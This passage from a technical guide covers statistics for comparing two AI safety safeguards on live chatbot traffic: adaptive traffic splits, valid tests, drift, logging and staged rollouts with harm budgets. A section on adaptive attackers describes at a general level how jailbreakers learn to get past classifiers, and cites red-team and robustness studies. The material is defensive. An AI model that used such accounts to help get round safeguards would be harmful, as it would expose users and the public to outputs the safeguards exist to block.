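$$Z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}Z_t.$$

In the example, $Z_1$ is 1.29 and $Z_2$ is 1.27, so $Z$ is 1.81. If the safeguards were equally good, a result at least this extreme would occur about 7% of the time.

If the safeguards are equally good and the batches are large, each $Z_t$ follows the same normal distribution whatever happened in earlier batches, so the combined statistic does too. The test remains valid even if harm becomes more common in both arms from one batch to the next, because it compares A with B only within each batch.

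The batchwise test loses some power because it ignores comparisons across batches. With the clipped shares in the example, it needs about 5% more traffic than the ordinary test. With B at 90% in the second batch, it needs about 31% more, partly because that batch gets the same weight as the first even though it provides little information about A. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with constant average outcomes, the batchwise test had slightly less power than a stabilised weighting method, but it controlled false positives better with fewer than about 300 observations.

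The developer could reduce the extra traffic needed by adding up the evidence from both batches before standardising it. In the first batch, A had 2.5 more harmful outputs than its half of the 15. In the second, it had 2.1 more than its 30% of the 13. Dividing the total excess of 4.6 by its standard deviation gives a test that needs 24% more traffic in the 90% case instead of 31%. But an extreme first batch then gets extra weight again, so the normal curve is only approximate.

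### Re-running the random assignment

A re-randomisation test needs no normal curve. If the two safeguards are equally good, every conversation would have ended the same way in either arm, so the developer can keep the outcomes and repeat only the random assignment. Simon and Simon, in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, give a general version that works with any test statistic:

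1. Keep the outcomes in the order in which they occurred.
2. Start again from the first conversation and assign each one at random under the original rule, updating the shares from the newly assigned record.
3. Calculate the test statistic for the result.
4. Repeat this many times (Simon and Simon use 500), and count how often the statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

Since almost all the information is in the harmful outputs, the software can redraw the assignments of only those outputs, and the arms' sizes follow closely from the shares. In the example, a fair coin assigns each of the first 15 harmful outputs to A or B. The resulting counts set a new clipped Thompson share, which is the probability of assigning each of the other 13 to A. A's two counts, one from each group, can form only 224 pairs, so the developer can calculate the probabilities exactly instead of sampling.

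An excess of at least 4.6 in A's arm has a probability of 5.2%. Counting equally large excesses in B's arm raises this to 10.4%, so the difference isn't significant. An exact test that treats the final traffic split of 40% and 60% as fixed gives 10.0%, so the single clipped change in traffic shares barely affected the result.

Simon and Simon tested the method in simulated trials of 50 patients, with treatment shares that adapted after the first 10. When the treatments were equally good but outcomes improved steadily over time, an ordinary rank test gave a false positive 20.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the re-randomisation test. However, that improvement was extreme, at ten standard deviations over the trial. With no improvement over time, the ordinary test's false-positive rate was 4.9%, so these simulations give little reason to distrust ordinary tests when conditions are stable.

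The treatment effects were chosen to give an equal split 90% power. The adaptive trials had 76% power with 50 patients and 85% with 100. Capping each treatment's share of patients at 67% raised power with 50 patients to 82%. These losses include the effect of the uneven split, so the test alone probably reduces power by less.

The method assumes that earlier assignments affect later outcomes only through the outcomes already recorded. A user who learns from one safeguard how to get past the other would violate this assumption. In one simulation where Simon and Simon made outcomes depend on the current allocation share, the false-positive rate rose only to 6.4%, but other violations could have larger effects.

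#### Exact calculation

For two arms with yes-or-no outcomes, Tang and colleagues and Baas and colleagues calculate the probability of every possible final record. Let $x$ be a record of $n$ patients with $S$ successes in total. If both treatments have the same success rate $\theta$,

$$\Pr(x)=g(x)\,\theta^{S}(1-\theta)^{n-S},$$

where $g(x)$ adds up the assignment probabilities along every path that leads to $x$. Once $S$ is known, $\theta$ cancels out and leaves

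$$\Pr(x\mid S)=\frac{g(x)}{\binom{n}{S}}.$$

A conditional exact test takes its threshold from this formula, while an unconditional one uses a single threshold strict enough for the least favourable value of $\theta$. Both keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% for every $\theta$. Calibrating the threshold at one assumed rate, as in ARREST, does not guarantee this.

Tang and colleagues found that the conditional test had the highest average power for Thompson sampling with a short or moderate burn-in. Baas and colleagues improve on it by using its p-value as the statistic in an unconditional test. They prove that if the allocation rule treats the two arms symmetrically, the unconditional test detects every difference the conditional test detects and may detect more.

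The calculation is practical for up to about 1,000 patients, far fewer than the 470,000 conversations in the running example. The developer can avoid this limit by conditioning on the number of harmful outputs in each batch, as in the 224-case calculation above. This also allows the harmful-output rate to change between batches.

The Bayesian posterior probability that B is better depends only on the prior and the final counts, because the allocation rule affects only $g(x)$, which doesn't contain the harm rates. A developer who only wants to report this probability can therefore ignore the rule. But declaring a difference whenever the probability passes 97.5% is a test, and its false-positive rate does depend on the rule.

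### Tests that are valid at every look

The tests so far assume that the developer analyses the result once, or adjusts the thresholds for planned interim looks. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t,U_t]$ that with 95% probability all contain the true value $\theta$:

$$\Pr(L_t\le\theta\le U_t\text{ for every }t)\ge 0.95.$$

The developer can therefore look after every conversation and stop whenever the answer is clear.

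Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, build such sequences by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed rate. If the proposed rate $v$ for A is right, the weighted outcome $\varphi_i$, which is $Y_i/e_i$ for conversations on A and zero for the rest, equals $v$ on average. Starting with 1 unit of money, the gambler has

$$W_t(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(\varphi_i-v)\bigr)$$

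after $t$ conversations, where $\lambda_i$ is a stake chosen before conversation $i$. If $v$ is right, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore rule out any rate against which the gambler reaches 20. This gives a lower limit, and a similar game gives an upper one. A two-sided 95% interval needs 40 units in each game.

The method works with shares that change in response to outcomes, as long as the developer knows each share and every share is above zero, which excludes rules that pick an arm with certainty. The upper limit needs care when harm is rare, because the basic method weights harmless outcomes. In an equal split, a harmless conversation counts as 2 if it went to A and 0 if it went to B, which creates about 50 times as much random variation per conversation as harm does. Waudby-Smith and colleagues reduce this variation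 by subtracting a predicted outcome before weighting. Predicting "harmless" every time removes nearly all of it, provided the developer sets the method's truncation constant at least as high as the largest weight.

To test whether A and B differ, it's simpler to bet on where each harmful output comes from. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) concerns this kind of test for counts in several categories. If the safeguards are equally good, a harmful output comes from A with probability $s$, A's allocation share at the time. A gambler who thinks A is twice as harmful multiplies their money by

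$$\frac{2}{1+s}\text{ if it comes from A,}\qquad \frac{1}{1+s}\text{ if it comes from B.}$$

These average to exactly 1 when the safeguards are equally good, so the game is fair however the traffic shares change. A second gambler bets that B is twice as harmful, and the developer declares a difference if either gambler reaches 40 units. In the example, the first gambler has 2.3 units after the first batch and 4.9 after the second, well short of 40.

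With an equal split and a true ratio of 2 to 1, the first gambler reaches 40 units after about 70 harmful outputs on average, close to the 68 that the sizing test needs. But it takes about 95 harmful outputs to have an 80% chance of reaching 40 units, so the developer has to be prepared to run the test about 40% longer than the sizing test in return for being able to stop at any time. The increase is larger if the true ratio differs from the one the gambler assumes.

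General-purpose methods can lose much more statistical power. A bound that holds without large-sample approximations had very low power in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, and Hadad and colleagues found confidence sequences "conservative but often wide".

### When an arm has only a handful of harmful outputs

Suppose an equal burn-in has produced 4 harmful outputs from A and none from B. This is weak evidence of a difference. If the safeguards were equally good, each harmful output would be equally likely to come from either, and all four would come from the same one 12.5% of the time. The table shows each method's result for this case and for the record of 28 harmful outputs.

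| Method | Result for the 28 harmful outputs | Result for 4 against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | p = 9% | p = 4.6% |
| Stabilised weighting | p = 9% | p = 4.6% |
| Batchwise test | p = 7% | p = 4.6% |
| Re-randomisation or exact test | p = 10% | p = 12.5% |
| Betting on the source of each harmful output | 4.9 of the 40 units needed | 3.2 of the 40 units needed |

The weighting methods and the batchwise test would all give a significant difference at the 5% level from just four harmful outputs, because they rely on a normal approximation. The weighting methods also estimate B's rate as zero with no uncertainty. Re-randomisation, exact tests and the betting test remain valid however few the harmful outputs, but they still need enough evidence to detect a difference.

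For a single planned analysis, the developer should therefore use re-randomisation or an exact test conditioned on each batch's harmful outputs. The betting test is better for continuous monitoring. Stabilised weighting is still useful for estimating how many harmful outputs B prevents, once each arm has produced a few dozen.

### What to log

The developer can't apply most of these methods afterwards without a record of how the software assigned the traffic. The log needs to contain:

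- **The allocation share for every conversation**, with the time and the arm assigned. Thompson sampling software that only compares random draws has to calculate the share as well, before each assignment.
- **The data available at each update.** A re-run must not use labels that hadn't arrived yet. With a three-day labelling delay, the software needs the time of each label as well as the time of the conversation.
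- **The original labels and any corrections.** The rule acted on the original labels, so a re-run has to follow how they steered the shares. The estimates of harm should use the corrected ones.
- **The rule itself**, including the prior, the clipping limits, the batch boundaries and the software version. If someone pauses an arm or changes a share by hand, the log should record the time and the reason, because a re-run can't reproduce a decision that followed no written rule.
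- **The probability that graders read the conversation.** If they read only a sample, the weight for a harmful output is one divided by the product of this probability and the allocation share. A harmful output from an arm with a 30% share, in a group where graders read one conversation in ten, counts about 33 times.

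## Changing traffic, attackers and users who meet both safeguards

The allocation rules assume that each safeguard has a harmful-output rate that stays constant throughout the test. On live traffic, the rate depends on who is using the system, how hard they attack it and what they have learned from the other safeguard. An adaptive split can then send more traffic to the worse safeguard, because the counts reflect changes in these factors as well as the difference between A and B.

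### When harm rises in both arms

Suppose safeguards A and B are equally good. In the first week, traffic is split equally and each lets through 1 harmful output per 10,000 conversations. In the second week, B's share rises to 90%, and a wave of attacks raises both rates to 5 per 10,000.

| | Conversations on A | Harmful outputs from A | Conversations on B | Harmful outputs from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
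| Week 1 | 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Week 2 | 20,000 | 10 | 180,000 | 90 |
| Both weeks | 120,000 | 20 | 280,000 | 100 |

A and B have the same rate within each week, but over both weeks B's rate is 3.6 per 10,000, 2.1 times A's rate of 1.7. This happens because 64% of B's conversations took place in the bad week, compared with 17% of A's. An analyst who ran an ordinary test on the pooled counts would conclude that B is worse, with a p-value of about 0.1%.

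Thompson sampling on the pooled counts would cut B's share from 90% to about 0.05%. If the attacks then stopped, A would handle nearly all of the third week's 200,000 conversations at the old low rate, lowering its overall rate to 1.25 per 10,000. B would have almost no new traffic to improve its record, so the error would grow, and B would look 2.9 times worse than A.

The same thing can happen when B is better. Suppose A lets through 2 harmful outputs per 10,000 in the first week and B lets through 1, and the attacks multiply both rates by five in the second week. The pooled rates are then 3.3 per 10,000 for A and 3.6 for B. Thompson sampling would reduce B's share to about 37%, even though B's rate was half of A's in both weeks.

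A fixed split doesn't have this problem. Qin and Russo (2022) explain in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* that when the shares stay constant, each arm's average is an unbiased estimate of how it would have performed on all the traffic during the test. If the shares change, the averages can be biased, by an amount that depends on how much the harm changes and how far the shares move. The table gives B's pooled rate as a multiple of A's, assuming that the two are equally good, that the test has two periods with the same amount of traffic, and that the first period splits it equally.

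| Rise in harm in both arms | B's share rises to 70% | B's share rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 2 times | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 5 times | 1.33 | 2.14 |

#### Cases from online experiments

Web companies have often met this problem. Microsoft's *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009) warns that gradually raising a new version's share of traffic makes it easy to pick the wrong winner because of Simpson's paradox, in which pooled data show a different result from the data within each group. Lathia (2017) quotes a case in which the new version had a much larger share of traffic on the last two days. Clicks per user on those days therefore counted more in its average and made it look worse than the old version.

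*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing test at Amazon that used Thompson sampling to compare two messages. After day 8, most of the traffic went to message A. On day 14 the difference wasn't significant, because B had received too little traffic. When the experimenter looked at the daily results, B had done better on most days. Fiez and colleagues also point out that daily traffic varied, so an update after one unusual day could affect the traffic split for much of a short test.

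Their other data include several marketing experiments that split traffic equally. Performance changed greatly from day to day, but the gaps between the versions were steadier. If safeguards behave similarly, comparing them within each day will give fairly stable results even when the overall level of harm changes.

#### Time trends in clinical trials

Medical statisticians call this problem patient drift. Villar and colleagues note that in a lung cancer trial that recruited from 2006 to 2009, more smokers enrolled towards the end. Robertson and colleagues summarise simulations by Villar and colleagues of 100 patients in groups of 10, where both treatments were equally good and their success rates rose by up to 24 percentage points during the trial. The false-positive rate stayed just above 5% with the Rosenberger target, but rose from about 9% to almost 15% with Thompson sampling and a growing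 exponent. It rose from 5% to almost 25% with a more aggressive rule that plans several patients ahead to maximise successes. With an equal split, the false-positive rate did not change.

Villar and colleagues regard a trend as a serious concern only if it changes the success rate by more than about a quarter. Few medical trials may see that much drift, but the harmful-output rate of a public chatbot could change several-fold in a day if an attack spreads, so a rollout of safeguards can't assume that trends will be small enough to ignore. The finding that rules which clip the shares, or protect the control arm's share, are much less sensitive to trends still applies to safeguards.

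### Comparing within periods

The developer can apply the idea behind the batchwise test to the allocation rule by keeping each safeguard's share of traffic fixed within a period and comparing A with B only within that period.

Let $s_t$ be A's share in period $t$, and let $r$ be A's harmful-output rate divided by B's. A harmful output in that period comes from A with probability

$$\frac{s_t\,r}{s_t\,r+1-s_t}.$$

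As in the sizing test, the overall level of harm cancels out. The developer can multiply these probabilities across all the harmful outputs to find how well each value of $r$ fits the record, then set B's share to the probability that $r$ is greater than 1. B would get about 50% in the example with equally good safeguards, and more than 99.9% before clipping in the version where it halves the harm. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling to Control for Time-Varying Effect* (2020) proposes a closely related rule, since the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of rates when harm is rare.

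Qin and Russo's version of Thompson sampling also accounts for when each assignment took place. They simulated a week-long test with 100 users a day and different behaviour on each day of the week. Their rule chose a final arm about as well as an equal split did and lost less during the test, while ordinary Thompson sampling did badly. But the rule needs a model of how performance varies over time, and its guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

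The batchwise and re-randomisation tests already allow for drift in the final analysis. Medical statisticians call a comparison within periods a stratified analysis, and *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) combines this analysis with allocation shares that change only between blocks of patients. Robertson and colleagues report that stratifying can eliminate the extra false positives, but that Korn and Freidlin found it also increased the number of patients needed.

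#### Why a minimum share is still necessary

Clipping alone doesn't solve the problem, but the minimum share it sets gives the within-period comparison enough data. If B's share in the second week had been 70% instead of 90%, B would still have looked 1.33 times worse in the pooled data, and Thompson sampling would have assigned it only 7% of the traffic before clipping. But the smaller arm would have handled 60,000 conversations that week instead of 20,000, so the within-week comparison would have had about 2.3 times as much information.

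Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that some such cost is unavoidable for a developer who wants to know the *current* difference between the arms. Suppose an arm's rate can drift by at most $L$ over the whole test, at a steady maximum speed, and the developer wants an interval no wider than $w$. Results go out of date after a fraction of roughly $w/L$ of the test. The developer therefore needs about $1+L/w$ fresh samples, each with about $1/w^2$ observations per arm. Up to logarithmic factors, the extra regret grows in proportion to

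$$\frac{1}{w^2}\left(1+\frac{L}{w}\right).$$

When drift is fast, halving the width leads to about eight times as many extra harmful outputs. These continue even if the same arm is best throughout, because the developer can confirm that the other arm is still losing only by sending it new traffic. In the running example, each new equal-split comparison allows about 23 extra harmful outputs, so repeating it every month allows about 270 a year.

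The theory assumes that the developer knows how quickly the rates can change. Sahu and Wells show that a method with low regret can't in general learn this safely from the data, because it may have too few recent observations of the losing arm. The theory also assumes that the rates change gradually, and an attack wave that begins within an hour violates that assumption.

#### When the better safeguard changes

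Comparing the arms within each period removes the effect of changes that affect both in the same proportion, but it can't produce a single answer if B is better on weekdays and worse at weekends. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates a similar case, where a new version of a fantasy football site suits frequent visitors but is worse overall. Frequent visitors tend to arrive early in the week, so Thompson sampling usually sent nearly everyone to the new version. Thompson sampling produced fewer sign-ups than a fixed split in 267 of 300 simulations.

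One solution is to use inverse-probability weighting, as Fiez and colleagues do, to estimate how much harm each safeguard would have let through if it had handled all the traffic. In the attack-wave example, the estimate for each safeguard is 120 harmful outputs in 400,000 conversations, so the false difference disappears. But A's estimate is much less precise than B's because A handled only a small share of the traffic in the second week.

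Another option is to base the shares only on recent data, but this can make matters worse if the window is too short. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) analyses an arm that is better on average but worse for half of every cycle. A rule that uses less than half a cycle of data has a substantial chance of choosing the wrong arm, while one that averages over whole cycles avoids the mistake. For a chatbot with a weekly pattern, the window should therefore cover full weeks.

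### Attackers who adapt

A safeguard's harmful-output rate also depends on who is attacking it, how much they have practised against it and what resources they have. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that attackers typically develop new attacks to get round defences that used to work. In Anthropic's paid testing programme, no single attack on one version of the filters got answers to all eight target questions that were nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert attackers outside the programme did find such attacks on the same filters, with substantial effort and automated tools.

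A model's resistance to jailbreaks depends partly on how people use it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared the same attacks on models with and without prior context, such as an instruction to act as an expert. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one such context made the attack succeed more often.

An uneven split gives attackers more practice against one arm. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts a day and need 3,500 attempts against either safeguard to find a way past it. If traffic is split equally, they get past both on day 7. If B has 70% of the traffic, they get past B on day 5 and A on day 12. For almost a week, B lets through more harm than A, although the two safeguards are equally hard to beat.

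Comparing A and B within the same period doesn't help here, because B really is letting through more harm that week. If the rule responds by moving traffic to A, attackers will get past A sooner, and the rule may then move traffic back to B. The opposite error, where B looks safer than it is, is just as likely at the start of a test. With a 10% share, B would need 35 days to receive 3,500 attempts, so a five-day test would end long before attackers had learned to beat it.

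To look for this pattern, the developer can plot each arm's harmful-output rate twice, once against the number of conversations the arm has handled and once against the date. If the two arms' curves match in the first plot but not the second, the attackers' learning probably explains the difference. A few dozen harmful outputs allow only a rough comparison, so someone should also read them to check whether the same approach recurs or a few accounts produced most of them.

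If one attack approach accounts for a sudden rise, it's better to freeze the traffic shares and test that approach against both safeguards than to let the allocation rule react. Paid attackers can also put equal effort into each safeguard, whatever its share of live traffic. Anthropic's rates of vulnerabilities per query adjust for unequal numbers of attempts, but they can't show how a less tested system would have fared once attackers knew it better.

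If the developer patches B during the test, B becomes a different safeguard. The comparison should then restart from the date of the patch, and the old results shouldn't count towards B's share of traffic.

### Users who meet both safeguards

The unit of assignment determines how often one person encounters both A and B. Smaller units provide more independent observations, but people can also cross between the arms more often.

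Users are most likely to meet both safeguards when each message is assigned separately. A reply under A can then shape the user's next message, which may go to B. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (2026) studies such carry-over effects. Suppose half of the difference between A and B comes from the safeguard used for the previous message. With messages split equally, the measured rates of harmful outputs per 10,000 messages would be 1.75 for A and 1.25 for B, instead of 2 and 1. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 280 harmful outputs instead of 68, so message-level assignment would need about four times as much traffic.

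Assigning traffic by conversation keeps each conversation under one safeguard, but people who return can still meet both. This matters little for people who receive a harmful output by accident, but more for persistent attackers, who may account for much of the harm.

**Assignment by account** keeps each user on one safeguard, except for people who have several accounts or share what works. The drawback is clustering, which raised the number of harmful outputs required from 68 to about 440 in the earlier example.

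Assigning whole organisations to one safeguard also stops colleagues from passing on what they learn to users of the other safeguard. But one large customer can dominate the result. If an organisation produces a fraction $f$ of all harmful outputs, the effective number of independent harmful outputs can't exceed about $1/f^2$, however long the test runs. For an organisation that produces 20% of them, the limit is 25. The test needs 68 to reach 80% power, so organisation-level assignment can't reach it if any customer produces more than about 12% of harmful outputs. The developer could instead assign that customer's accounts separately, or leave the customer out of the comparison.

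For most public chatbots, it is probably best to assign safeguards by account when adaptive attackers are the main concern, and by conversation when they aren't. Assigning them by message is hard to justify for any safeguard that changes what the model writes.

#### Changing shares when accounts stay put

When each account stays on one safeguard, an adaptive rule can change the split only among accounts that haven't been assigned yet. If existing accounts produce 80% of conversations and are split equally between the two safeguards, assigning 70% of new accounts to B raises its share of all conversations to only 54%.

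It creates another kind of drift, because frequent users arrive first. According to the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, accounts assigned late in a test are less likely to belong to frequent users, so data from only the latest period isn't representative. The blog's solution is to group users by the period in which they were first assigned, compare the arms within each group, and weight each group by its share of all users.

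The developer could move existing accounts to the better arm, but their users would have met both safeguards. A gap between the move and the next counted conversation, known as a washout period, can remove some short-lived effects, but it won't make an attacker forget a method that worked. *Designing Time Series Experiments in A/B Testing with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that long washouts reduce the effective sample size. Leaving out two days of every seven, for instance, discards 29% of the data.

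### Harm that takes weeks to confirm

A grader can recognise an insult immediately, but specialists may need weeks to confirm that an answer gave real help with a serious crime. Early traffic shares therefore reflect the harms that are quickest to detect.

Suppose A lets through 0.4 quickly confirmed harmful outputs and 1.6 slowly confirmed ones per 10,000 conversations, while B lets through 0.8 and 0.2. B still lets through half as many harmful outputs overall. But after two days of equal traffic, A has 4 confirmed harmful outputs and B has 8, so Thompson sampling reduces B's share to 13%. A minimum share of 30% makes the error smaller, but if the slow labels arrive after three weeks, the remaining 19 days still produce about 38 more harmful outputs than an equal split would have.

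Waiting until every label is final would prevent this, but the equal-split test would be over before the first slow label arrived. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which delays hardly affected power as long as more than 60% of the outcomes were available by the end of recruitment. A developer with a three-week delay for most serious harms would have far fewer than that.

Medical researchers sometimes use a surrogate, an early result that predicts the final one. The 1994 fluoxetine trial used one to update its urn. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) designs experiments around a surrogate index, which combines early information into a prediction of the long-term effect. A developer could use past cases to estimate the probability that each type of early flag will be confirmed as serious harm, then add up those probabilities instead of counting only confirmed cases.

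The surrogate has to predict equally well in both arms. If the past cases all come from A, the index may miss the kinds of serious harm that B lets through. Robertson and colleagues note that missing labels cause a similar bias when the outcomes still missing differ from those already observed.

The developer can check for this by recounting the same batch after one day, one week and four weeks. If B is behind in the early count but ahead in the later ones, quick labels are a poor basis for setting the traffic shares. It's then safer to keep the split equal or nearly equal, and to delay the final comparison until the slow labels for both arms are complete.

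## Fitting the split into the stages of a rollout

A staged rollout combines the split with an exposure limit and a stopping rule. The exposure limit caps how many conversations safeguard B may handle before anyone knows much about it. Without this cap, an equal split gives B half the traffic on the first day, even if B has a serious bug. The stopping rule ends the test, which can otherwise hold B at 5% of traffic for months without showing whether it is better.

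### A harm budget for the whole release

The phased-release algorithm of Li and colleagues sets the exposure limit from a budget. Let $H_t$ be the number of harmful outputs B has let through by the end of stage $t$, minus the number A would have let through in the same conversations. The developer chooses a budget $K$ and a tolerated probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, and requires that after the last stage $T$

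$$\Pr(H_T>K)\le\delta.$$

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. **Divide the tolerance over the stages.** If stage $t$ gets a tolerance of $\Delta_t$, the product of all the terms $1-\Delta_t$ must be at least $1-\delta$. Five equal stages with an overall tolerance of 5% get 1.02% each.
2. **Estimate how much of the budget B has used.** Nobody can observe what A would have done in B's conversations, so the estimate uses A's own arm.
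3. **Find the largest next stage.** B gets as many conversations as possible, up to half the traffic, while the probability that $H_t$ exceeds the budget stays within $\Delta_t$. If no number of conversations satisfies this, B gets none.
4. **Run the stage and repeat** with the new data.

If the early stages go well, the limit loosens and B soon reaches half the traffic. Li, Mao and Bojinov note in *Balance Risk and Reward*, the conference version of the paper, that the algorithm solves a relaxed version of the original problem, so it may not find the fastest schedule.

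The budget covers only the risk of choosing B. If B is better, $H_t$ falls below zero, and the harm that A lets through in the meantime doesn't count against the budget. The algorithm limits that harm only indirectly, by making each stage as large as it can.

#### A worked first stage

Suppose the developer thinks B might let through as many as 10 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, five times A's rate, and sets a budget of 20. In $m$ conversations, B would let through $0.0008m$ more harmful outputs than A on average, with a variance of about $0.0012m$. By a normal approximation, B stays within the budget with 95% probability if

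$$0.0008m+1.645\sqrt{0.0012m}\le 20,$$

which allows about 16,000 conversations. A stage of 15,000 would stay within it with about 97% probability. If the developer plans five stages and gives the first one only its 1.02% share of the tolerance, the limit is about 13,000.

The size of the second stage depends on what happens in those 13,000 conversations. The table assumes that the developer knows A's rate from its logs and starts with a prior for B equivalent to having seen one harmful output in 1,000 conversations.

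| Harmful outputs from B in the first stage | Largest second stage for B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67,000 conversations |
| 5 | 19,000 conversations |
| 13 | About 4,000 conversations |

At 100,000 conversations a day, B could go straight to half of the next day's traffic after the first result. The last row shows that the developer needs a separate rule for dropping B. A would have let through only 2.6 harmful outputs on average, so B's 13 are overwhelming evidence that it is worse, yet the algorithm still allows B a few thousand more conversations because some of the budget is left.

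These figures come from a count model. Li and colleagues' main algorithm assumes normally distributed outcomes and estimates their variance from the data, which is risky when harm is rare. If B handled only 1,000 conversations in the first stage and its true rate were 10 harmful outputs per 10,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. In that case, the estimated variance would be zero, and the algorithm would treat B as known to be harmless. The rule for dividing the tolerance doesn't depend on the normal model, so the developer can keep it and use a count model for the rest.

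#### How well it keeps to the budget

Li and colleagues simulated releases of ten stages with 500 users each. With a tolerance of 5%, the releases exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time for four kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no outcomes. But the yes-or-no outcomes happened about half the time, so the simulations provide little evidence about harm this rare.

In a fifth simulation, the new version got worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to control the risk. It sizes each stage using results from earlier stages, so it always underestimated the damage. A safeguard that attackers are gradually learning to beat would produce the same pattern. The algorithm lets the developer hold back part of the budget for later stages, which provides some protection. In another simulation, where the new version began badly and then improved, holding back budget also let the new version reach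 half the traffic sooner.

Li and colleagues also tried Thall and Wathen's tempered Thompson sampling on the release that began badly, using a prior that the new version was worse. The release started too aggressively with a small exponent and proceeded too cautiously with a large one. This is probably because an exponent near zero splits traffic equally regardless of the prior, while a large one gives the new version almost no traffic even when the prior only mildly favors the old one. Neither setting kept to the budget. They saw the same rigid pattern in a simulation based on a six-stage release at LinkedIn.

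That isn't surprising, since Thompson sampling has no budget constraint. The comparison is good evidence that the rule can't set exposure limits by itself, but it doesn't cover the case where a developer sets the cap with another method and uses Thompson sampling within it.

### LinkedIn's earlier framework

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's quantitative framework for phased releases, which has four phases: small stages to limit risk, a stage at the split with the most statistical power to measure the effect, optional larger stages to check that the servers can cope, and an optional long-term comparison group. LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year, and each took an average of four stages, lasting about six days each.

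People wasted much of this time waiting for significant results in stages too small to produce them. In Xu and colleagues' example, a change that cuts revenue by 1% goes undetected during two weeks at a 10% share. Two days at 50% would be enough to detect it and would lose less revenue. Small stages can also do harm when testing a safeguard, but the harm comes when B is *better*, because more conversations stay on A during the test. If B gets 13% of traffic for one day, its 13,000 conversations leave 87,000 on A, which produce about 9 extra harmful outputs. Spreading the same 13,000 over six and a half days at 2% leaves 637,000 on A, which produce about 64.

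To decide when to raise the share, the LinkedIn system multiplies the relative change in a metric by the fraction of users affected and the proposed share. It then tests whether the result is below a tolerated limit. Repeating an ordinary test every day would make errors more likely, so the system uses a sequential test to decide whether to raise the share, not raise it, or wait.

Xu and colleagues replayed the system on 484 past experiments. It recommended a larger share after one day in 58% of them, and all of those recommendations still held after seven days of data. The system would have roughly halved the time to reach a 50% share. This shows that the early recommendations were stable, but the seven days of data included the first day, and nobody checked the recommendations against the true effects.

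Two of LinkedIn's settings are unsuitable for safeguards. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of raising the share when the risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of holding back a release that is safe enough, because it can identify bad experiments quickly. The system also recommends raising the share if the test is still undecided after seven days. If B had 1% of the traffic and let through twice as much harm as A, after a week it would have let through about 3 harmful outputs where A would have let through 1.4. That difference is far too small to settle the test, so the default would give the worse safeguard more users. For a safeguard, an undecided test should leave the share unchanged.

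### Stopping early instead of tilting

The main alternative to an adaptive split is an equal split with a few planned checks, where the test ends as soon as one safeguard is clearly better. Each check needs a stricter threshold than a single final test would, because every extra check increases the chance of finding a significant difference even if the safeguards are equally good. At the usual 5% threshold, three evenly spaced checks give a false positive about 11% of the time, and ten give one about 19%.

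Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, treats the 5% as an allowance to use up gradually. Let $t$ be the fraction of the planned harmful outputs that the test has collected so far, and let $\Phi$ be the normal distribution function. A common choice for the allowance used by that point is

$$\alpha(t)=2-2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt t}\right).$$

This comes to 0.07% a third of the way through the test, 1.6% at two-thirds and 5% at the end. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of looks in advance, but their timing mustn't depend on which safeguard is ahead.

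For looks at 24, 48 and 72 harmful outputs, a simple rule that follows the boundary O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 comes very close to this. The rule is to declare a difference if one arm has at least 18 more harmful outputs than the other. This requires counts of at least 21 to 3 at the first look, 33 to 15 at the second or 45 to 27 at the third. The false-positive rate, calculated exactly, is 4.9%.

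The third threshold is the same 45 that a single exact test at 72 harmful outputs requires, so the earlier looks don't reduce the test's power. Because harmful outputs come in whole numbers, the single test has a false-positive rate of only about 4.4%, which leaves room for the false positives that the early looks add. In the running example, the power is still about 81%, and the test ends by the second look about 45% of the time. On average it needs 61 harmful outputs, or about 405,000 conversations instead of 480,000.

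#### How it compares with a tilt

Stopping early reduces the average number of extra harmful outputs from 24 to about 20. Giving B a fixed 70% share instead reduces it to about 16, but only if the developer favours the right safeguard. Doing both would reduce it to roughly 14.

The ranking changes if some traffic stays on A outside the test. With a fifth of the traffic in the test, ending the test 75,000 conversations sooner moves another 300,000 conversations from A to B and avoids about 30 more harmful outputs. The 70% split lengthens the test by about 57,000 conversations, which adds about 23 harmful outputs outside the test.

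The medical evidence is mixed. In Thall and colleagues' comparison, an equal split with four checks had higher power and fewer false positives than Thompson sampling, but it gave more patients the worse treatment. Korn and Freidlin's main comparison left out early stopping. In the ARREST trial, all the benefit to later patients came from stopping early.

Stopping a test early exaggerates the difference between the safeguards. The test can end at the first look only if the observed harm in one arm is at least seven times that in the other, even if the true ratio is 2 to 1. The developer should treat such a result as good evidence about which safeguard is better but poor evidence about how much better it is.

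### When one case is enough to halt

Some harms are so grave that one confirmed case should halt the test instead of counting towards a rate. If a safeguard lets through usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, it makes no sense to wait and see whether the other arm does the same.

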